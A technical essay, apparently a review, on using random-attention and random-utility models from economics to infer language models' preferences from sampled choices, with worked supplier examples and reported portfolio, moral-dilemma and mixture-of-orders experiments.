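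Cattaneo and colleagues prove that the only preferences we can infer under monotonic attention are these comparisons and whatever follows from them by transitivity. They also prove that the model fits the data exactly when the comparisons contain no cycle. For example, it cannot fit a chooser who always picks a over b, b over c and c over a in menus of two, but sometimes picks each of them from all three. Removing b from the menu of three lowers a's share to zero, removing c lowers b's to zero, and removing a lowers c's to zero. That would put a above b, b above c and c above a, which is a cycle.

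An analyst can learn more by adding an assumption about menus of two. Cattaneo and colleagues assume that neither option is alone in the consideration set more than a share φ of the time, where φ is at least one half. If the chooser picks a over b more often than φ, some of those choices must come from a direct comparison, so a ranks above b. The analyst has to choose φ, and setting it too low can give the wrong ranking. For example, the assistant that ranks supplier a first picks b in 65% of forced choices between the two. An analyst who set φ at 0.6 would conclude that it prefers b, although it picked b only when it considered b alone.

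### A rival assumption

A weak assumption can still be wrong, and a different one can reverse the inference. Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Overload*, restrict the attention that each option receives instead of the probability of each consideration set. They assume that an option's chance of being in the consideration set never rises when the menu grows. This would be true, for instance, of someone who works through a fixed list of favourites and stops after a certain number. They compare the two assumptions on these choices:

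| Menu | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| {a, b} | 80 | 20 | – |
| {a, c} | 80 | – | 20 |
| {b, c} | – | 50 | 50 |

Removing c lowers b's share from 30% to 20%, and removing b does the same to c's share. Under monotonic attention, b would have to rank above c and c above b, so no ranking fits. Under attention overload, the chooser picks b 30% of the time from the full menu, so it must notice b at least that often there, and at least as often in the smaller menu {a, b}. But it picks b only 20% of the time from {a, b}, so it must sometimes notice b and pick a instead. This means a ranks above b, and by the same argument a ranks above c.

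Evidence from experiments on people is mixed on which assumption is more realistic. In a travel-mode experiment by Wang and Zhu, discussed in the same paper, monotonic attention was compatible with the ranking participants reported and ruled out rankings that put an objectively worse option first. But in experiments that observed consideration directly, monotonicity was among the harder conditions to satisfy.

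Both assumptions also require a single stable ranking. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2021) lets both preferences and attention vary. It proves that monotonic attention then fits any data, unless the distribution of preferences is the same for every menu. If a language model switches between several rankings, and the suppliers on the list affect which one it uses, a fall in a's share does not establish how the model ranks a and b.

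### Which rankings survive a finite sample

Because the answers are sampled, an observed fall in an option's share may be due to chance. Cattaneo and colleagues handle this by testing every possible ranking separately. A ranking is compatible with monotonic attention if removing an option a from a menu never lowers the share of any option b ranked below a. Each ranking therefore implies a list of inequalities. The procedure measures how far the estimated shares violate each inequality, in standard errors, and takes the largest violation. It then simulates how large the largest violation would be by chance and rejects the ranking if the observed one exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulated values.

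The rankings that survive form a confidence set. In large samples, any ranking compatible with the true choice probabilities has at least a 95% chance of being in it. If every surviving ranking puts a above b, that is evidence that the chooser prefers a to b. If none survives, the data reject the model. With five options, a computer can easily check all 120 rankings, each with up to 80 inequalities, but ten options have more than 3.6 million rankings.

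The free R package *ramchoice* (Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) implements these tests. Version 3.0.0, released in September 2026, covers both monotonic attention and attention overload.

Small violations of regularity take many answers to detect. A single test at the 5% level would need about 1,200 answers per menu to have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point rise in b's share in Brady and Rehbeck's example. It would need about 10,000 for the smaller rise in a's share.

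Collecting more answers does not always identify the full ranking. Cattaneo and colleagues simulated choices among five options, using a set-weight rule that favours larger consideration sets. With 50 to 400 choices per menu, their procedure rejected the true ranking far less than 5% of the time. But even with unlimited data, five rankings would have remained possible. All five put the second to fifth options in the right order, but the best option could be anywhere, including last. To rule out the ranking with the best option last, they had to add the assumption about menus of two, with φ below about 0.85.

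### Giving each option a turn as the status quo

Kovach and Suleymanov (2023), in *Reference Dependence and Random Attention*, vary the status quo instead of relying on changes to the menu. Each option serves as the status quo in turn, and the chooser always considers the status quo. Attention to the other options can depend on the menu and the status quo in any way.

Suppose the order form arrives with supplier x ticked, and the assistant changes it to y. The assistant considered x because x was the status quo, and it considered y because it picked y. It chose y after considering both, so it must rank y above x. Because this argument uses only one answer, it holds regardless of how attention would change if the menu or the ticked supplier were different.

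For example, take the assistant that ranks supplier a first, with the same attention probabilities as before, except that it now always considers the ticked supplier. With all three on the form, its choices in percentages are:

| Ticked supplier | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| c | 30 | 56 | 14 |

Supplier a replaces b or c when either is ticked, b replaces only c, and c replaces neither. These three versions of the form give the whole ranking. For ten suppliers, ten versions would be enough, whereas the set-weight rule needs 1,023 menus.

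The method can recover every ranking this way only if attention has full support, meaning that every consideration set containing the status quo has some chance of occurring. If y ranks above x, the assistant then sometimes considers exactly x and y, and changes x to y. Kovach and Suleymanov prove that choices fit this model exactly when they meet three conditions, which they illustrate with a job seeker:

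- **No-Cycle Condition.** If she sometimes leaves Michigan for New York, and sometimes leaves New York for California, she never leaves California for Michigan. With two options, this means that if y ever replaces x, x never replaces y.
- **Status Quo Asymmetry.** If she never leaves California for New York, she sometimes leaves New York for California.
- **Nontrivial Reference Effect.** Wherever she is, she sometimes stays.

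They also prove that the ranking is unique. Without full support, only the No-Cycle Condition remains, and the ranking may have gaps. For example, a job seeker who never moves between New York and California has not shown which she prefers.

An option can be chosen less often when it is the status quo than when another option is. Suppose that a and b are premium suppliers, c is a cheap one, and the assistant prefers a to b and b to c. When c is ticked as the status quo, the assistant notices b 90% of the time and a 10%, so it picks b 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Ticking b leads it to think about premium suppliers, so it now notices a 60% of the time and keeps b only 40% of the time. Ticking b guarantees that the assistant considers b, but also makes it more likely to notice a, and here the second effect is larger. The method still ranks a above b, because the assistant switches from b to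 a. If the assistant notices each option independently, with probabilities that do not depend on which option is ticked, making an option the status quo cannot reduce how often it is chosen.

An earlier theory by Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu (2017) also combined limited attention with a bias towards the status quo. According to Kovach and Suleymanov, it differs from their model because its chooser always makes the same choice in the same situation, and its attention process does not depend on the status quo. The earlier theory can explain why changing the status quo reverses a choice between two other options. But because it has no randomness, it does not predict how often an assistant gives each answer, which is what repeated sampling measures.

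The method also depends on knowing the status quo. Even when no supplier is ticked on the form, an assistant might treat the best-known supplier, or the first one listed, as its starting point. Kovach and Suleymanov prove that their model without full support fits every possible pattern of choices if the status quo is hidden and can change freely across menus and answers. Any pattern could come from a chooser that starts from each option as often as it picks that option and never switches.

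*Random Attention and Unobserved Reference Alternatives* (Bansal, 2025) gets further by assuming that the hidden reference options are the same in every menu. There can be several, and the chooser considers each of them whenever it is available. With full support, the choices then identify all the reference options. They also show how every other option ranks against the references, but not how two options rank against each other if both compare the same way with every reference. Adding independent attention identifies these remaining rankings, but adding monotonic attention does not.

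A tick on an order form makes clear which option the experimenter meant as the status quo, but it doesn't ensure that the assistant considers that option. An assistant that ignores the tick and fills in the form from scratch might compare only a and b, and pick a. If c was ticked, someone using the method would conclude that the assistant prefers a to c, though it never compared them. The assumption that the assistant always considers the status quo seems to me the one most in need of a check in a language model, because the rest of the argument follows from it.

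### When no answer has zero probability

The status-quo method has a more immediate problem with sampled answers. It counts y as better than x only if y sometimes replaces x and x never replaces y. But softmax gives every token a positive probability at any temperature above zero, so x and y can each replace the other unless the system truncates the distribution. The No-Cycle Condition then fails for every pair, and the method rejects the model without recovering any ranking. Kovach and Suleymanov point out that a random utility model has the same problem if every ranking has a positive probability. Bansal's conditions would not avoid it, because they also depend on options that the chooser always or never picks.

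The obvious fix is to ignore replacements rarer than some cut-off, but the result may then depend on the cut-off. For example, if y replaces x in 12% of answers when x is ticked, and x replaces y in 2% when y is ticked, a cut-off of 5% would exclude only the second replacement, while a cut-off of 1% would exclude neither.

| Cut-off | Replacements that count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Both | The model is rejected |
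| 5% | y replacing x | y ranks above x |
| 15% | Neither | No answer |

At 15%, the version with full support would also be rejected, because two options that never replace each other violate Status Quo Asymmetry.

Taking more samples does not solve this. If x replaces y in none of 1,000 answers, the 95% upper bound on the probability of replacement is still about 0.3%. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 answers without a replacement. Even then the probability would not be zero, because softmax gives every option a positive probability.

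A cut-off is easier to defend if it has a meaning. Let ε be the largest share of answers that are slips, meaning that the assistant picks an option while a better one is in its consideration set. If x ranked above y, every replacement of x by y would be a slip, because the assistant always considers x when x is ticked. A replacement rate above ε therefore shows that y ranks above x. In the example, we can recover the ranking if we assume that at most 5% of answers are slips, but a limit of 1% contradicts the data, so either more than 1% of answers are slips or the model is wrong.

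The inference based on monotonic attention is robust to slips for the same reason. If slips from a given consideration set are equally common on every menu, removing b can lower a's share by at most ε when b is the better option, so a larger fall still shows that a ranks above b. Slips could not plausibly explain the shopper's fall of 35 points, but they might explain the rise of less than two points in Brady and Rehbeck's example.

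Choosing ε is harder. An experimenter could estimate it by adding a plainly worse option, such as the same supplier at a higher price, and counting how often the assistant switches to it. That estimate would be too low for close comparisons, because under softmax slips are more common when two options have similar scores.

If attention plays no part, we can skip the cut-off and infer that the assistant prefers y because 12% is more than 2%. For example, suppose that the temperature is 1, that ticking an option adds 2.94 to its logit, and that y's logit is otherwise 0.95 higher than x's. Softmax then produces the 12% and the 2%, and y is the option with the higher score. With unrestricted attention, however, the assistant might rank x first but almost never notice it when y is ticked. The 2% would then be the few occasions when it did notice x, and the 12% would all be slips. Only a limit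 on slips can exclude this possibility.

### How strongly a cue can pull attention

Cues such as a tick, a "recommended" badge or a sentence that names one supplier might affect what an assistant considers. Cheung and colleagues ask how much of a cue's effect on attention an observer can infer from choices and from how often each option is highlighted.

In their model, there is some set of options the chooser would consider without the cue. With probability β, the highlighted options enter the consideration set. If they do, then with probability α they replace the original set, and otherwise they join it. The chooser then picks the best option in the resulting set.

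If attention without the cue is unrestricted, choices can put an upper limit on β but can never show that it is above zero, because the chooser might have considered the same options anyway. Suppose every prompt highlights the best supplier but the assistant picks it only 10% of the time. The assistant would pick that supplier whenever the highlighting worked, so β is at most 10%.

A lower bound on β is possible if attention without the cue is monotonic. Cheung and colleagues derive it for the case where highlighted options always replace the original set (α = 1). Suppose the ranking is a, b, c, and each prompt has a badge on one supplier. When all three are available, b has the badge in 80% of prompts and c in 20%, and the assistant picks a 20% of the time, b 50% and c 30%. When a is removed, b has the badge in only 20% of prompts and c in 80%, and b's share falls to 35% while c's rises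 to 65%. Under monotonic attention, removing a better option cannot by itself lower b's share, so the badge must have caused the fall. b's share fell by 15 points when its badge frequency fell by 60, so β is at least 15/60, or 25%. c's share rose by 35 points when its badge frequency rose by 60, so β is at most 35/60, or about 58%.

These calculations take the ranking as given, but the same bounds can also help find it, because they rule out any ranking that leaves no possible value of β. Cheung and colleagues simulated 66,000 sets of choices among five options, often with many menus missing. On average, the choices determined the order of five to seven of the ten pairs, and more when the cue had a stronger effect.

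An experimenter who writes the prompts knows exactly how often each supplier has the badge, which is hard to know in studies of shoppers. But the model assumes that a cue changes only what the chooser considers. An assistant might reasonably take "recommended" as evidence that a supplier is good and rank it higher. Anyone using the bounds would then mistake a change in preference for a change in attention. A badge that the prompt describes as randomly assigned would be a better test, because it gives the assistant no reason to change its ranking.

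## The case that the randomness is only decoding noise

All the methods so far assume that a model's answers vary partly because it compares different options on different occasions. Buchanan and Foster don't assume this. When the answer is a single token, the network computes the same logits every time for the same prompt, and the only random step is the draw from the softmax distribution. They therefore treat the logits as utilities and the draw as noise.

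The argument uses an old result from economics. Give every token i a total score

$$U_i = u_i + \tau\,\epsilon_i$$

where $u_i$ and τ are again the token's logit and the temperature, and $\epsilon_i$ is a random number drawn separately for each token from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. If the software always wrote the token with the highest total, token i would win with exactly the probability that softmax gives it. Softmax is therefore a random utility model, the one that economists call multinomial logit. The terms are easy to confuse, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, because economists use "logit" for a model of choice probabilities and machine learning researchers use it for the raw scores.

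Someone who fits this model to human choices has to estimate the utilities, because nobody can observe them. With a language model whose weights are public, one can simply read the scores. To connect them to tastes, Buchanan and Foster assume that

$$u_i = \kappa V_i + \zeta$$

Here $V_i$ is the utility of the option that token i stands for, κ converts utility into logit units, and ζ is a constant that all tokens in a prompt share, so it cancels out of every comparison. They also assume that κ is the same in every prompt.

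The same formula can fit data produced without sampling. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a multinomial logit to answers given at temperature zero, and treats the random term as unobserved variation between dilemmas.

### Twelve models choose a portfolio

In June 2026 Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models that answer without extended reasoning. Seven had open weights, which anyone can download and inspect, and five were private models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All twelve are older and weaker than the best models of late 2026.

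Each prompt described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and ended with "I choose Option", so that the next token would be A or B. Returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%, giving a grid of 170 portfolios.

To cancel position effects, the experimenters showed each pair of portfolios twice, swapping the labels A and B the second time. Suppose the logit of A is 1.5 higher than that of B in the first version and 0.5 lower in the second. The preference for the portfolio first labelled A is half the difference between 1.5 and −0.5, which is 1.0. The advantage of being option A is half their sum, which is 0.5.

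For the open-weight models, one pass through the network gave the exact logits. For the private models, Buchanan and Foster mostly estimated the probabilities from 20 to 50 answers per prompt, sampled at temperature 1 without truncation.

The first three columns below are indices from 0 to 1, where 1 means full consistency.

| Model | Identical options | Transitivity | Independence | Scale κ | Risk aversion β |
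|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
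| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

The models did well on the tests about the portfolios themselves. Whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model gave it the higher probability. When the models compared three portfolios two at a time, the resulting rankings almost never formed a cycle. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score on this test, at 0.857.

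They did much worse when A and B described the same portfolio. An index of 1 means that the two labels split the choices evenly, and 0 means that one label always wins. Seven of the twelve models scored below 0.02. This bias also appears when the portfolios differ, according to Buchanan and Foster's own appendix, although they write that it appears only when the portfolios are exactly the same and therefore costs nothing. The appendix reports how often the open-weight models stay with the same label after the portfolios swap places. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of the pairs that traded one against the other and in 42% of the pairs designed to have equal utility. A company choosing between suppliers usually faces a trade-off, so position could decide a fair number of its choices.

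The independence index compares the odds of choosing one portfolio over another before and after adding a third, worse than both, to the prompt. For a single pair, an index of 0.920 means the odds changed by a factor of 1.17, and an index of 0.122 means they changed by a factor of about 15. By this measure, Llama 3.1 (8B) is the most stable model and Gemma 4 the least.

That ranking depends heavily on κ. The index measures changes in logit units, so a model with a large κ scores badly even when its utilities move only a little. Dividing by κ converts the change into percentage points of expected return. If we treat each model's average index as if it came from a single pair, the change is about 1.8 points for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 (8B). This moves Gemma 4 from last place to third and Llama from first to tenth. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) cites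 Wilcox's related warning that the precision of logit choices is not comparable across contexts unless one first puts utility on a common scale. For the Claude and GPT models, sampling error lowers the index further, because a chance movement in either direction counts as a violation.

### Measuring a risk attitude and changing it

To estimate risk attitudes, Buchanan and Foster give a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ the utility

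$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

A positive β means risk aversion, and all twelve estimates are positive. The differences between models are large enough to change decisions. For example, suppose a safer portfolio has a 6% return and a 15% standard deviation, and a riskier one has 12% and 30%. With the estimates for Qwen 3 (8B), the utilities are 5.2 and 8.8, and the formula predicts that it picks the riskier portfolio 75% of the time. For Ministral 3, the utilities are 3.0 and 0.1, and the formula predicts that it picks the safer portfolio only 57% of the time. Ministral's utility gap is not much smaller than Qwen's, but its κ is about a third as large, so noise affects its choices more.

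The estimates depend heavily on how the prompt is written. Two rewordings each lowered Ministral's β from 0.0114 to 0.0043, which would reverse its choice in this example. A more compact layout lowered Llama 3.1 (8B)'s β from 0.0091, the second-highest of the twelve, to 0.0002, which is close to indifference to risk. A measured β therefore describes a model together with a prompt rather than a fixed trait of the model.

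The quadratic formula also fits some menus much better than others. It explains 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps on menus that Buchanan and Foster selected to make estimation precise, but only 48% to 71% on pairs drawn at random from the grid. The unexplained variation can't be decoding noise, because reading logits involves no sampling. The logits depend on the portfolios or the prompt in ways the formula leaves out.

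Buchanan and Foster then changed the risk attitude of Llama 3.1 (8B) by fine-tuning it until its logit gaps matched those implied by a β they chose. On menus the model had not seen in training, they recovered a β of 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. Both estimates are close, but each misses its target by more than three standard errors, so the targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals, not inside them as Buchanan and Foster claim.

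When the training aimed mainly at matching the utilities, the independence index fell from 0.920 to 0.355 for the lower target and 0.587 for the higher one. Adding penalties, including one for letting a dominated option change the odds, raised it to 0.948 and 0.800. But the first round of training had also raised κ from 0.04 to about 0.7. Measured in points of return, as above, the change in the odds shrank from 4.2 to about 2.1 and 1.3, and then to 0.1 and 0.6 with the added penalties. So the training seems to have made the utilities steadier even where the index got worse. It also produced models whose preferences the experimenters knew in advance, which is rarely possible with people.

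### What the attention tests conclude from fixed scores

Now suppose that the decoding-noise account is exactly right for the supplier assistant, and that each supplier and the default keep the same score whatever else is on the menu. Writing $w_x = \exp(u_x/\tau)$ for the weight of x, the choice probabilities are

$$p(a,A)=\frac{w_a}{w_d+\sum_{x\in A}w_x}$$

Weights of 30 for a, 56 for b, and 7 each for c and the current supplier give the original shares on the full menu. In percentages, the rest follow:

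| Menu | a | b | c | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 30 | 56 | 7 | 7 |
| {a, b} | 32.3 | 60.2 | – | 7.5 |
| {a, c} | 68.2 | – | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| {b, c} | – | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| {a} | 81.1 | – | – | 18.9 |
| {b} | – | 88.9 | – | 11.1 |
| {c} | – | – | 50 | 50 |

This assistant has a stable utility, with b at the top. Neither attention test finds it.

Removing b raises a from 30% to 68%, and removing a raises b from 56% to 80%. The removal test needs one of the two shares to stay the same, but both rise, and each rise counts as evidence that the removed supplier ranks higher. The same happens with any pair and any fixed scores, because removing an option takes its weight out of the denominator and so raises every remaining share by the same factor. Manzini and Mariotti note that a Luce rule could leave one option's share unchanged when another disappears only if the missing option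 had a weight of zero.

The odds of choosing each option over the default are 30 to 7 for a, 56 to 7 for b and 7 to 7 for c, in every menu that contains them. Since no option changes another's odds, the odds test finds no preference when applied to the exact probabilities. But with 1,000 answers per menu, the estimate of how much b changes a's odds has a standard error of about 16%, so someone who compared the raw estimates without allowing for chance would often infer a false ranking.

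Weaker assumptions don't help. Fixed scores never violate regularity, so they reveal nothing under the monotonic attention of Cattaneo and colleagues either.

A set-weight rule can fit the same table without using preferences. In this version, the consideration sets {a}, {b} and {c} have weights of 0.30, 0.56 and 0.07, the empty set has 0.07, and every larger set has zero. Brady and Rehbeck require positive weights, so this is a limiting case of their rule, but their recovery formula yields these weights. For {a, b} it gives 0.93 − 0.37 − 0.63 + 0.07 = 0, and the other larger sets also get zero. On this reading the assistant never compares two suppliers and may rank them in any order, whereas on the decoding-noise reading it compares all of them every time and puts b first. Choice frequencies cannot distinguish the two readings, even with unlimited data from every menu.

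A few hundred answers would be enough to distinguish fixed scores from independent attention, provided some menus leave out b. The assistant that ranks a first and notices it 30% of the time gives the same shares as fixed scores on both the full menu and {b, c}. When b is removed from the full menu, a's share stays at 30% under independent attention but rises to 68% under fixed scores.

### Scores that change with the menu

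The measured violations of independence count against the simple form of the decoding-noise account. If the scores were fixed, adding a dominated portfolio could not change the odds between the other two. Those odds changed in all twelve models, though sampling error may explain part of the change in some of the private models.

The decoding-noise account can fit any set of positive choice shares from a single prompt, because softmax reproduces them exactly when each logit equals τ times the logarithm of the option's share. An exact fit on one menu is therefore no evidence of how the model arrived at its scores. The claim that a model has a utility function can only be tested by comparing choices across menus, as Buchanan and Foster recognise when they describe their axioms as restrictions to test.

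An attention process could be hidden in such scores. On the full menu, the assistant that follows independent attention and ranks a first picks a over c by 30 to 7, a logit gap of 1.46 in a's favour at temperature 1. Without b, it picks c over a by 35 to 30, and the gap becomes −0.15. Anyone who read the logits as utilities would conclude that removing b had made c better than a, although the assistant's ranking never changed.

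Independent attention does not explain the portfolio results either. In its forced-choice version, adding a third option that ranks below the other two leaves the odds between them unchanged, and every model correctly treated the added portfolio as inferior when choosing between two. The set-weight rule allows the odds to change because a poor option can draw attention to one of its rivals. The odds could also change because a network scores the portfolios differently when it has a third to compare them with. Evidence from other changes to the menu may help separate these explanations.

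The evidence still favours Buchanan and Foster where the prompt is short and the answer is one token, because nothing random happens in the network before the token is drawn. No consideration set is literally drawn at random in that case, so an attention model can only describe the pattern of probabilities. In a longer answer, the early tokens are random and could determine which options the later text compares.

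The open-weight models also showed a strong preference when one of two portfolios was plainly better, with log odds averaging 6.1, or about 450 to 1. Under the forced-choice version of independent attention, with equal attention to both portfolios, a model could overlook the better one only about once in 450 prompts. These models hardly ever behave as if they had missed one of two options described in a sentence each, though this doesn't show what happens with a list of forty suppliers.

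Their high transitivity is weaker evidence, because independent attention can produce it too.

### What a logit gap leaves open

Logits have practical advantages over sampled answers. A single pass gives the probability of every label, including options that top-p truncation would remove or that might never appear in thousands of answers. One can therefore check, without sampling error, whether removing b changes a's score. Logits also separate the model's scores from the temperature. Sampled choices reveal only the ratio κ/τ, so if a provider hides the temperature, one can't tell from choices alone whether a model has weak preferences or a noisy decoder.

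The main limit is access to token probabilities. Buchanan and Foster report that OpenAI and Anthropic do not supply them through their interfaces, although Sun and Zhang had recorded them for GPT-4o in the diaper experiment. Several tokens can also stand for the same label, such as "A" with and without a space before it, so one has to add up their probabilities before computing a gap.

We can't tell from a logit why an option scored low, because different causes could produce the same value. The network might have scored c low because of its price and delivery record, or the description of c might have had little effect on the computation, perhaps because it came late in a long prompt.

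An economic theory of attention shows how the two can combine in one score. In the theory of rational inattention, a chooser pays for information about the options and decides how much is worth buying. Matějka and McKay, whose work *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice* builds on, show that this also produces logit choice, with probabilities proportional to

$$q_i\,\exp(v_i/\lambda)$$

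where $v_i$ is the value of option i, λ is the cost of information, and $q_i$ is how often the chooser picks i on average over all the situations it expects to face. Taking logarithms gives a score of $v_i/\lambda + \ln q_i$, which mixes the value of the option with a habit of choosing it.

In the supplier case, b's 56% share and a's 30% share put b's score 0.62 above a's. That may mean that b is better. But if the assistant habitually picks suppliers like b four times as often as suppliers like a, habit contributes ln 4, or about 1.39, to the gap, so the value term must favour a by about 0.76. For a language model, familiarity with a brand from its training text might act as $q_i$, though nobody has shown that it does.

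A small gap can also mean that two options are hard to compare, as *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) explains for human choice. Suppose someone picks a over b 90% of the time and b over c 90% of the time. If each option has a fixed score, these 9 to 1 odds multiply, so a should beat c by 81 to 1. If a beats c only 60% of the time, the two may still differ a lot in value but be hard to compare. However, when Si reanalysed two experiments that pooled many people's choices, differences in taste explained such patterns better than difficulty did, so we can't assume that difficulty is the explanation, even for people.

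Changing an option's description is more informative than looking at its score once. Suppose a 10% price cut raises c's logit by 0.5 when c comes first in the list and by 0.05 when it comes third. A preference for low prices would not by itself explain the difference. More likely, the price has less influence on the computation when it appears later. If the cut has a small effect in every position, we can't tell whether the assistant has a weak preference for low prices or fails to use the price wherever it appears.

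## The case that a model has several preference orders

If a model has one fixed set of scores and decoding noise is the only randomness, its choices cannot form a true cycle. The model picks the higher-scoring of two options more than half the time, so if it usually picks a over b and b over c, it must also usually pick a over c. Cycles are therefore evidence against this account, unless chance or the design of the prompts produced them.

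In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found very few cycles in large models. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, and they presented each pair in both orders. A model that picked at random for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all trios of outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%.

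Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility to every outcome. In their model, the utility of outcome x varies from answer to answer, following a normal distribution with mean $m_x$ and standard deviation $s_x$. The chance that x beats y is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2+s_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and they conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

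The low cycle rate is weaker evidence for a single order than it looks. Many trios from such a varied list include an easy comparison, such as the kayak over the asteroid. A model with several orders would rarely cycle on these trios if all its orders agreed on the easy comparison.

### Looking for smaller inconsistencies

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models four tasks of 50 items each. The models had to pick the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the more populous of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. For each task, the researchers gave every model all 1,225 pairs in four wordings and both orders. The models have 7 to 35 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026.

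The test uses strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter requirement than the absence of cycles. If a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 70% of the time, a must beat c at least 70% of the time. If a beats c only 65% of the time, the deficit is five points, even though there is no cycle. Chawla and colleagues average these deficits over all trios.

To estimate the deficit that chance alone would produce, they fitted a curve that converts the gap between two items' average win rates into a win probability. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls. They simulated 1,000 data sets from it, and the observed deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. It remained significant when they fixed both the wording and the order of the options. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive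 rather than an old woman, and, by a wide margin, the old woman rather than the athlete.

These results are evidence against a single order with independent noise that has the same distribution for every item. They do not rule out every random utility model, in the usual broad sense, or even every model with one order of average utilities. The formula of Mazeika and colleagues, for example, can fail the test because it gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose a has a mean utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while b and c have means of 0.2 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. Then a beats b 66% of the time and b beats c 92% of the time, but a beats c only 69% of the time.

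When the order of the options is fixed, position bias is another possible explanation. In each fixed condition, the item that comes earlier in the data set is always in the same position, so the bias doesn't cancel out. Suppose a model scores c one logit above b and b one logit above a, and being listed first adds 1.5 logits. If the prompts always list the options alphabetically, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 62% of the time. These wins form a cycle even though the model has only one preference order and a position bias. With gaps of 4 logits and a bias of 6, each win rate rises to 88%.

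Averaging the two orders removes cycles of this kind. The pooled test averages them, but it also mixes the four wordings, which can create other inconsistencies. A test that averaged the two orders within each wording would address both problems.

### How many orders the mixture finds

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model has several lists of scores and draws one of them for each answer. With probability $\pi_k$ it uses list k. It then picks at random with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise follows the scores $\theta$ in that list:

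$$p_{ij}=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}}+e^{\theta_{jk}}}\right]$$

"Recovering Language Model Preferences with Random-Consideration-Set Models" allows up to five preference lists and reports an effective number, which equals 1 if one list has all the weight and 5 if five lists share it equally. For human answers to the runaway-car dilemmas, the lists have weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, so the effective number is about 2.6. An asterisk in the table marks a fit that did not converge well.

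| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

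Some of the lists are easy to interpret. The largest human component favors children and pregnant women, while the second largest favors doctors and executives over them. Gemma 4's only list resembles that of the largest human component.

Others look more like mistakes than values. DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver third among the 50 cities in two components and 41st in the largest one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion.

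The best evidence for the mixture is that it predicts comparisons it was not fitted to. In tests that held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, it did at least as well as a single list of scores in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. But "Recovering Language Model Preferences with Random-Consideration-Set Models" compares the mixture only with single-list models that use the same kind of noise for every item. A single order with unequal variances or uneven attention might also have improved the predictions.

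In eight of the 28 fits, the effective number of lists is 1.00, yet the model still fails the transitivity test on the same task with the wording and order fixed. OLMo's half-life answers have the fifth-largest excess deficit reported, but the mixture fitted to them has only one list. Something other than several orders must be causing the failures in these cases. Two other fits come close to the maximum of five lists, and in simulations the method recovered five lists less reliably than four or fewer.

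Pairwise answers also give little evidence of which orders are in the mixture. Each answer compares only two items, so the data don't show which answers came from the same order. A model that uses the order a, b, c half the time and c, b, a the other half picks each item in every pair 50% of the time. The same is true of a model that splits its answers evenly between a, c, b and b, c, a, and of one that answers at random. The estimated number of orders therefore depends partly on the method's assumptions about noise and on a prior that favours few orders.

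### A test that reads probabilities directly

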